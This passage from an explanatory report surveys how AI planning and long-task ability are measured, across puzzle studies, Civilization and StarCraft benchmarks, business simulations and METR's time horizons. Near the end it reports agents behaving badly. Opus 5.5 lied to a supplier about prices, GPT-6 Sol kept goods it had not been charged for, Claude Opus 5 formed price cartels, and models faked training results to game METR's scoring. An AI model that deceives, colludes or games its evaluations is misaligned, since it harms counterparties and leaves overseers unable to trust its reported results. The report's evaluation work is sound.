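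This is good evidence that reasoning models can be very reliable at mechanical steps. But adding numbers is unusually forgiving for a long task, since the order doesn't matter and nothing unexpected happens. Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. They admit that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

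### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about planning and execution concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023.

The plan, by contrast, is short. The solver moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

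In June 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Past a certain puzzle size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. The paper concludes that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

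Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus, argues that the test measured something else. He makes three main objections:

- The full list of moves is very long, and a model in an earlier replication had stopped partway, explaining that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
- Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so no model could have solved them.
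- When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right. He calls this test preliminary, because he could afford only a few trials.

Output length is the weakest explanation for the failure at 10 disks. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens, so the whole list would take about 10,000, and the models had 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that the models chose to stop early. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list but not a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues report in their revised paper that with 10 disks the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 moves.

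A failure of planning doesn't fit the results well either, because a model that can write the program has the plan, even if it learned it from one of the many copies online. Already having the plan would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. But writing the program doesn't show that the model can execute the plan, because a computer makes all the moves.

Execution errors are the remaining explanation, and the compounding formula shows how much they could account for. A model with a 50% chance of reaching move 100 without an error is about 99.3% accurate per move. It would complete all 1,023 moves about once in 1,200 attempts. The Apple team made 25 attempts at each size, so a small, constant error rate would have looked like a total collapse. Sinha and colleagues also interpret the result as models following the right plan for many moves and then making a mistake.

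A constant rate of execution errors still doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10. The models also reasoned less on larger puzzles, which would be odd if they were only making occasional slips. They seem to have approached larger puzzles differently, and Lawsen may be right that they were cutting the work short.

River Crossing better supports the Apple paper's claim about planning. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen's objection applies only to versions with six or more pairs, which Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but the models typically went wrong by the fourth. Compounding errors can't explain such early failures in a model that gets 100 moves right elsewhere.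 Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles are rarer in the training data.

A further experiment in the revised paper is less convincing. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to show that the Tower of Hanoi wasn't the only puzzle where giving the model an algorithm didn't help, so they repeated the test with a checker-jumping puzzle and again found no benefit. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a search method that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so the experiment didn't test execution alone.

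Later models have gone well past 1,023 steps on other tasks. GPT-5 produced both its 2,176 additions and its long lift plan without tools. These results contradict the conclusion some readers drew from the Apple paper, that a thousand correct steps in a row is a fixed limit for language models. However, neither is a Tower of Hanoi result, and neither shows how well GPT-5 would do on River Crossing.

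### Stated plans in a strategy game

These puzzles all give the model every relevant fact, but in *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) an agent sees almost nothing unless it requests the information with a tool. The benchmark uses 76 tools to connect language models to Civilization VI, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations over more than 300 turns and can win in six ways, for example through science or culture.

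The study covers 23 complete games from April 2026: eight each by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, six by Gemini 3.1 Pro and one by Kimi K2.5. The agents won three of them. After each turn, the agents had to fill in a diary, including concrete actions they planned for the next five to ten turns. The researchers took 142 of these commitments from 13 games and had another model judge whether the agent carried them out within ten turns. Full execution earned one point and partial execution half a point. Claude scored 48.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 63.2% and Gemini scored 65.8%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

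Over 20 turns, the combined score rose only from 57.7% to 63.4%, and 27.5% of the commitments were still not carried out at all. If the agents were merely slow, the extra time should have raised the score much more.

These figures don't show how often the agents lost track of their plans. A player who intends to found a city and then finds an enemy army on the site should change the plan, but the score counts this as a failure. Andrews and colleagues say they can't separate poor follow-through from sensible replanning. They also didn't choose the diary entries at random, so the percentages describe only these commitments.

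The agents' poor monitoring is harder to excuse. They had written advice to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the agent didn't check at all during the last 20 turns. Checking might not have saved any of these games, but it would have taken only one tool call.

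Wilkinson, one of the study's two lead authors, describes a game from the same project in his essay *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). The agent had strong trade and alliances and was close to a diplomatic victory. For about a hundred turns, it did not detect that French culture was spreading through every city on the map. By the time it did, it had no peaceful way to respond, so it built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won.

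A formal planning test can't detect this weakness because its task file lists every fact at the start. In the game, a sound plan based on what the agent has seen may already be out of date, and the agent will find out only if it asks.

### Stated plans on agent benchmarks

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied a similar question using three fairly small models on four benchmarks. In the ordinary set-up, the model first wrote a plan, then chose actions one at a time, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. It could still see the plan but didn't have to follow it. A program then checked whether the model had carried out all the steps of its plan in order, allowing extra actions in between.

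The researchers compared this with a loop that had no plan and with four harnesses that each had a planning method built in. The first held the model to a fixed plan, the second let it revise the remaining steps after each result, the third split the task into subgoals, and the fourth tried several plans and kept the best outcome. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | Runs that followed the written plan | Success with no plan | Success with a written plan | Success with the best harness |
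|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 27% | 44% | 48% | 92% |
| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 68% | 46% | 47% | 58% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 25% | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 45% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

Writing a plan first made hardly any difference to success. The agents departed from longer plans more often. On ALFWorld, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. The compounding formula explains part of this decline, since a plan counts as not followed if the agent skips even one step.

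The exact percentages are uncertain, because the program agreed only weakly with two human judges on whether the agent had followed its plan in a sample of 100 ALFWorld runs. The judges agreed just as weakly with each other, so the question is evidently hard for people to answer.

The results only partly support the idea that agents fail because they don't stick to their plans. The harness that held the model to a fixed plan raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 48% to 56%, but Qwen3.6's only from 54% to 55%. Gemma 4, which had done very badly in the ordinary loop, gained far more, from 15% to 52%. For the two stronger models, most of the improvement came from splitting up the task or trying several plans. Trying several plans also gives the model several attempts, so the 92% isn't a fair comparison with a single run.

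Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans themselves. On ALFWorld, these ratings barely predicted which tasks the agents would complete, with correlations no higher than 0.18. The model rated most plans highly, which left little room for a correlation to appear, and it may have missed differences that mattered.

### The second premise

The second premise is generally false. It is closest to true when the model has all the facts and each step is mechanical. GPT-5 could already work through about 2,000 such steps in 2025. The premise is much less reliable when the agent has to find things out for itself and the situation changes while it works, so a good score for written plans is little evidence of success under those conditions.

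However, the gap may be easy to narrow. A few lines of code in the harness could check the rivals' progress every 20 turns, even if the model doesn't. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat an agent's failure to carry out its plans as a lasting limit on what the model can do.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared writing plans with acting and found a large drop between the two. Repeating their comparison with current reasoning models would be the most direct test of the premise. The drop might be much smaller today, since reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task.

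## Testing strategy in simulated businesses and games

An agent can follow its plan faithfully and still fail because the plan was bad. In Blocksworld, a validator finds the fault before the agent carries out the plan, but a business owner may find it only months later, when the money runs out. Simulated businesses and games test whether a model can make good decisions when mistakes may take that long to show.

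### What a simulation adds to a planning task

Simulated businesses add chance and changing conditions to the hidden facts, late payments and rivals that already make the haulage firm's year hard to plan. The firm's advertisements may bring in three customers or thirty, so a good decision can still turn out badly. Fuel prices may rise during the year, so a route that made money in spring may lose money by autumn.

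The goal also differs from that of a formal planning task. The firm tries to end the year with as much money as possible, and no particular state counts as success. A validator therefore can't pass or fail a plan, so most of these tests report a single number, the final cash. In its formal description of a simulated start-up, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for each step as the change in the company's funds. Over a whole run, these changes sum to the final funds minus the starting funds, so the agent with the highest total reward also has the highest final balance.

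An agent's final balance is easy to score but hard to interpret. An agent may end the year with $8,000 because it planned well, had prior knowledge of soft drink prices, kept working when other agents stopped, or was lucky.

### A year with a vending machine

The company Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storage room to the machine, sets prices and collects the coins. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

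Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the terms after the agent shows interest, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year:

final balance = $500 + money collected from sales − payments to suppliers − daily fees − refunds

The location costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money on day 250. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a good agent stops ordering towards the end and sells what it has.

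Andon Labs normally runs each model five times and reports the average. The table combines its leaderboard with results from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers three newer models, each run six times.

| Model | Average final balance, late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
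| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

With so few runs, small differences mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the margin on Opus 5's average is $2,094 either way, according to the leaderboard. Even Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol is only about as large as Astra's margin of $1,074.

Andon Labs also estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, assuming that the machine makes $206 a day for 302 days of the year. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that, so there is plenty of room above the current scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance. But the estimate does not come from a person playing the simulation, and a competent shopkeeper might make well below $63,000 under the same rules.

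### What the balance measures

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports that every model had runs that failed in the first version of the test. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or entered what the paper calls "meltdown" loops, and they rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around the point where the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause. At that time, the final balance depended heavily on whether the agent avoided these failures.

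The best models now complete the simulated year without a collapse in performance. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate and are good at getting low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Because all the leading agents last the year, endurance can't explain much of the difference between them, and bargaining probably explains a good deal of it.

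One unexpected result fits this reading. In a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recalled that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. His team first suspected a problem with the benchmark. He then attributed the drop to a change he found in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. By his account, Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to teach business skills.

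Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model with and without that part, and other things surely changed between the two versions. But if Petersson is right, the score largely reflects what a model has learned about buying and selling. A drop or rise in the score would then be weak evidence that a model had become worse or better at long-range planning.

Dishonesty can also raise the balance. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so the lies it counts aren't slips of memory. Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that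 GPT-6 Astra never lied. But the two balances alone don't show which agent earned its money honestly.

### Spending first and earning later

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is designed to make an agent invest large sums that pay off much later, whereas in a vending-machine business a bad price shows up in the next day's sales. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional subscription-software company, for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends if its cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, advertising, research and negotiating with large customers, as well as a database of 19 tables.

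The company's cash changes each day roughly as follows:

change in cash = subscription payments + income from in-product advertising − servers and computing − support and operations − product development − research − marketing

Fixed rules decide almost everything. For example, a customer subscribes if the product's quality is above the minimum they will accept at its price. The researchers chose fixed rules partly because the language model that plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. The agent sees only who subscribes, who leaves and who complains on a simulated social network, not each customer's minimum or how they perceive the product's quality. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

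Suppose the agent is considering a research project. The numbers are invented, but the order of events follows the simulation. The project costs $120,000 on the day it starts and takes 30 days. The better product then attracts 2,000 customers, each of whom pays $20 a month more than it costs to serve them. The first bills go out 30 days after the project ends. A project that starts on day 30 therefore brings in $40,000 on day 90 and the same amount every 30 days after that.

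| Case | Income by day 500 | Gain or loss | Day the project has paid for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project starts on day 30 | $560,000 | +$440,000 | 150 |
| The same, but a competitor takes half the new customers before the day-120 bill | $300,000 | +$180,000 | 210 |
| Project starts on day 390 | $80,000 | −$40,000 | Never |

An agent that starts the project on day 30 has less cash until day 150 than if it had done nothing. If it judges its decisions by the weekly balance, it will conclude that the project was a mistake. It has to keep enough cash for wages and servers during those months, and to know that the same project is a bad idea in the last quarter of the simulation. In the actual simulation, it knows none of these figures in advance, and the length of a project and the improvement in quality are partly random.

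When Claude Opus 4.7 ran into difficulty, it tended to cut spending and wait. This kept the company in business in two of its three runs, but the better of those two ended with only $70,620, because a company that doesn't invest has very few paying customers.

### Why a simple program won

In the current version of the paper, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu give 16 models three runs each and rank them by their best run. Only three models ended with more than the $1 million they started with. The table shows these three and three others that also have Vending-Bench results. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are outside the top ten on Vending-Bench 2, where tenth place is $7,343.

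| Model | CEO-Bench, best of three runs | Bankruptcies in three runs | Vending-Bench 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 | Below $7,343 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 | Below $7,343 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 | $10,937 |
| GLM-5.2 | $54,327 | 2 | $8,314 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 | $7,524 |

The two tests rank the models differently, although the rankings should be similar if both measured one general ability to plan for a business. Opus 4.8 scores well below Opus 4.7 with the vending machine but well above it with the software company. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.8 had lost any general planning ability, and supports the view that Vending-Bench rewards a narrower set of commercial skills. However, three runs are very few, and ranking by the best run favours risky strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt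 around day 190 in both runs other than its best. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its average across the three runs is about $3.8 million.

A program without a language model ended with $15.76 million, more than any of the models. It keeps its prices fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts its server capacity to recent use. The comparison is uneven because Chen, Narasimhan and Liu chose the program's settings by trying many combinations and keeping the best one, while a model has to find a workable strategy as its only company runs out of money. The program's success shows that a fixed strategy can do well even in a changing market, so the difficulty may lie more in finding a good strategy early enough than in constantly revising it.

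CEO-Bench scores also depend heavily on the version of the test, so a score means little without its date. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported results for 14 models from an earlier version. Fable 5 had $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 had $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 had $21.3 million. The same program beat all the other models, again with $15.76 million. GPT-5.5's score has since fallen to $33,260. The program's score is unchanged, which suggests that the market stayed the same and that GPT-5.5's score fell because of the harness or the luck of a few runs, although the researchers may have carried the program's old figure over.

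Final cash is also an incomplete measure of a company's condition. GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420, so its $11.3 million belonged to a company with no customers. Fable 5 still had customers in the last week. An investor would value the two companies very differently, but the score counts only the cash. It also leaves out earlier success, such as the $6.58 million GPT-5.5 had partway through a run.

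### Clients that can't be trusted

YC-Bench tests whether an agent can learn from its own failures. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and pays wages that rise with every completed job. About a third of the contracts come from clients who secretly add work after the agent accepts, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. These contracts pay well, so the agent can't avoid them by looking at the price and has to notice that jobs for certain clients keep failing.

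A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. Suppose every contract is worth $10,000 and the agent completes all the honest ones. If it picks clients at random, and 32% of the contracts are traps whose deadlines it misses, it earns an average of $5,680 per contract before wages (0.68 × $10,000 − 0.32 × $3,500). If it avoids the bad clients, it earns the full $10,000 per contract. Serving honest clients repeatedly also builds their trust, which can halve the work on later contracts.

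He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Seven of the 12 ended with less money than they started with. Half of the models accepted contracts from bad clients more often than they would have by choosing at random. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones might do better.

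The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation and a notepad the agent can write to. Use of the notepad was the strongest predictor of success. In about two-thirds of the runs, the agent never wrote down which clients to avoid, so it lost that information when the harness dropped the relevant turns.

An agent that forgets which clients cheated it will plan badly, but it's debatable whether the forgetting is itself a failure of planning. A harness that listed each client's record in every prompt would remove the problem without changing the model, and would probably raise the model's score. YC-Bench therefore measures both planning and whether the agent keeps notes. That is a fair test of an agent that has to manage its own memory, but it may underestimate how well the same model would do in a company with ordinary accounting software.

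### Ratings and opponents

Games such as chess usually report a rating instead of an amount of money. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (result − E), where K is a constant that the organisers choose. With K = 20, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

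The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change its predictions. On LLM Skirmish, an arena where models write programs that fight one another in a strategy game, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of 100 games in early 2026 and had a rating of 1778. The formula predicts an 85% win rate against opponents rated about 300 points lower. The rating alone doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 was a strong player or the best of a weak group.

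Elo also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If bot A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, all three may end up with the same rating even though each matchup has a clear favourite. If the organisers then add three more bots that resemble B, A's rating rises even though A has not improved.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) dropped Elo for similar reasons. Each model has one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. The program plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, ten of which are competitive bots written by people. A model's score is the average win rate of five such programs. Since the opponents never change, adding a new model doesn't alter the scores of older ones, and McPheeters can compare models from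 different years more directly.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 come next, with scores between 37 and 39 out of 100. Astra wins only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots. This isn't a fair comparison with programmers, because one hour is far less time than people spend on such bots, but the test clearly leaves room for better models to score higher.

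Using a fixed set of opponents makes the scores harder to interpret, because the models can practise against the same 13 bots that later determine their score. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Matches against a few bots the models had never seen would show whether this practice made them better players or only taught them to exploit those seven.

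Opponents matter in business simulations as well. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut one another or make deals. Andon Labs put its three newest models through both versions:

| Model | Alone | In the arena with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

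All three models earned less in competition than alone. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 earned about a quarter less, while Opus 5.5 earned an eighth less, which brought it about level with Grok 4.7. The arena results come from only four games, and the $164 difference between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too small to be meaningful.

An agent's balance depends on which opponents it faces. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. An agent can charge more if a competitor at the same location agrees to fix prices, so a high balance may be the result of collusion. Win rates in a two-player game don't have this problem, because one side's gain is the other side's loss.

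### One model in two harnesses

The same model can get very different scores on the same test depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

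Context management determines which earlier moves and results remain available to the model. This probably matters a great deal in a game whose rules the player must discover, because a model that loses an early observation has to make it again.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the score for comparing models, which is sensible because the 99.9% score also reflects software that Astra's competitors didn't have. The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a user could get the system to do. A reader who saw only the lower score would think that Astra still fails a good part of the test, although changing the software removes almost all of those failures.

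A developer's own harness doesn't always help. When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu replaced their simple harness with the developers' own, Claude Code for Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, both models acted less often per simulated day and ended with less money. Both harnesses are designed for software engineering, and the researchers suspect that their built-in instructions caused the decline. The open-source harnesses they tried first couldn't manage context reliably for 500 days. Because every harness can affect the result, a low score may reflect the match between the harness and the task more than the model's ability.

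The first version of StarSkirmish ran every model in the same harness. Version 0.2 runs each model in its own developer's harness, with the reasoning setting raised to the maximum, so nobody can tell how much of a model's change in results between versions comes from the harness and how much from the reasoning setting.

### Separating planning from knowledge, persistence and luck

The design of a benchmark can narrow down the possible reasons an agent did well, even though the final score can't show the reason. The four main tests differ a good deal in how much their designs do this.

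| | Vending-Bench 2 | CEO-Bench | YC-Bench | StarSkirmish v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines results | Partly a language model that plays the suppliers | Almost entirely fixed rules | Fixed rules | The rules of the game |
| Runs per model | Usually five | Three with the same random seed | Three with different seeds | Five programs, 234 games each |
| Reported score | Average | Best run | Average | Average |
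| Comparison without a language model | An estimate on paper | A tuned program | A simple greedy program | 13 fixed bots |
| Further measures | Rate of tool use | Survival, forecasts, choice of advertising | Notes, share of bad clients accepted | Practice games |

Luck is the easiest problem to deal with. A random seed is a number that fixes a simulator's random draws. Because CEO-Bench uses one seed for all runs, differences between a model's three runs come mostly from the model's own behaviour, but the one simulated market may suit its strategy. YC-Bench guards against that by using three seeds. With only one run per seed, though, an evaluator can't tell whether a high score came from an easy market or an unusually good run by the model. Several runs on each of several seeds would solve both problems, but the main obstacle is cost. Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run cost $265, and a single Vending-Bench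 run with GPT-6 Astra costs $810. StarSkirmish can run many more games because the model finishes its work before they start. Even so, the best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five programs were 18 points apart.

CEO-Bench provides the best evidence on persistence. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all 500 days in all three runs, but none of them ever ended above the starting balance. When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested ended with a profit. They conclude that most models are weak even at coordinating decisions toward a short-term goal. That may be true, but 50 days leaves little time for any investment to pay off, so the result would be more informative alongside the rule-based program's score over the same 50 days. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made a profit in the earlier version, so a profit was at least possible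 there.

Domain knowledge is the hardest factor to separate from planning. Vending-Bench uses real products and a real city, so a model that already knows the wholesale price of a can of cola has an advantage. Invented companies reduce this advantage, but general business sense still helps. CEO-Bench includes some measures closer to planning itself. Each week the agent has to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, which shows whether it understands the delayed effects of its decisions. CEO-Bench also measures how much of the agent's advertising budget went to the most effective channel for each customer group, which the agent can learn only from its own data. A third measure, how often the word "if" appears in the agent's notes, is a much cruder sign of planning. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better on the first two measures than three weak models, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

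Giving the model the simulator's rules at the start would be a more direct test. If its score then rose sharply, missing information had been lowering it. If the score stayed low, the model could not plan well even when it knew the rules.

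## Measuring task length in human working time

METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for each, whereas benchmark scores such as bank balances, win rates and coverage can't be converted into one another. Forecasters rely heavily on the time horizon. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

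### From human times to a horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful testers' times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is 60 minutes, while an ordinary average would give 75. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates, mostly by experts.

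Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The formula gives a success rate of 50% when t equals h, and 80% when t equals h × 2^(−1.39/β), which is the 80% horizon.

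The table shows two invented agents and five invented tasks. The agents' results differ only on the longest task, which agent B completes in half of its runs.

| Human time | Agent A, successes in six runs | Agent A, fitted curve | Agent B, successes in six runs | Agent B, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 | 98% | 6 | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 5 | 87% | 5 | 79% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 50% | 3 | 63% |
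| 256 minutes | 1 | 13% | 1 | 43% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 | 2% | 3 | 25% |
| **50% horizon** | | **64 minutes** | | **158 minutes** |
| **80% horizon** | | **24 minutes** | | **15 minutes** |

Three successes on one long task raise agent B's 50% horizon to more than double. They also shorten its 80% horizon, even though agent B did at least as well as agent A on every task. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve and lower it for short tasks.

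METR uses well over a hundred tasks, so a single result usually has little effect on its estimates. But few of the tasks were long, and the best models began to solve them. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who put the estimate at about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20.

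Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but timing people on them is expensive. The hardest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one. METR enlarged the suite in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger version as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

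### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

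*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also says this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of 207 days, or a little more than threefold growth in a year.

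Faisal gives no interval for either figure, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was thirteenfold, so "a working week" is best read as a rough estimate. Naam cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models, but it is extrapolated from a general capability index, so it isn't an independent measurement of long tasks.

The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where the program can check answers at once, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months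 whether the choice was right.

A plan that runs for months has the same difficulty, so this result is a reason to doubt that week-long coding ability will extend to month-long management. But scoring a philosophical argument doesn't require a sequence of actions, so a model could be bad at it and still be good at planning.

METR has also introduced an "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost, and the agent is cheaper only below it. METR used a public contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

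The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. The agents could find a cheap improvement but got little from a larger budget. However, they started from an already highly optimised program, and newer models might do better.

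### Runs in which the model cheated

In the same contest, models repeatedly took shortcuts that faked a good result, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish. A scoring program that checks only the final number would count such a run as a success. METR therefore searches its time-horizon runs for cheating, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

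Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to count it. Suppose an agent attempts a four-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly once, cheats three times and fails twice. Its success rate is 17% if the cheating runs count as failures, 33% if the evaluator drops them, and 67% if they count as successes.

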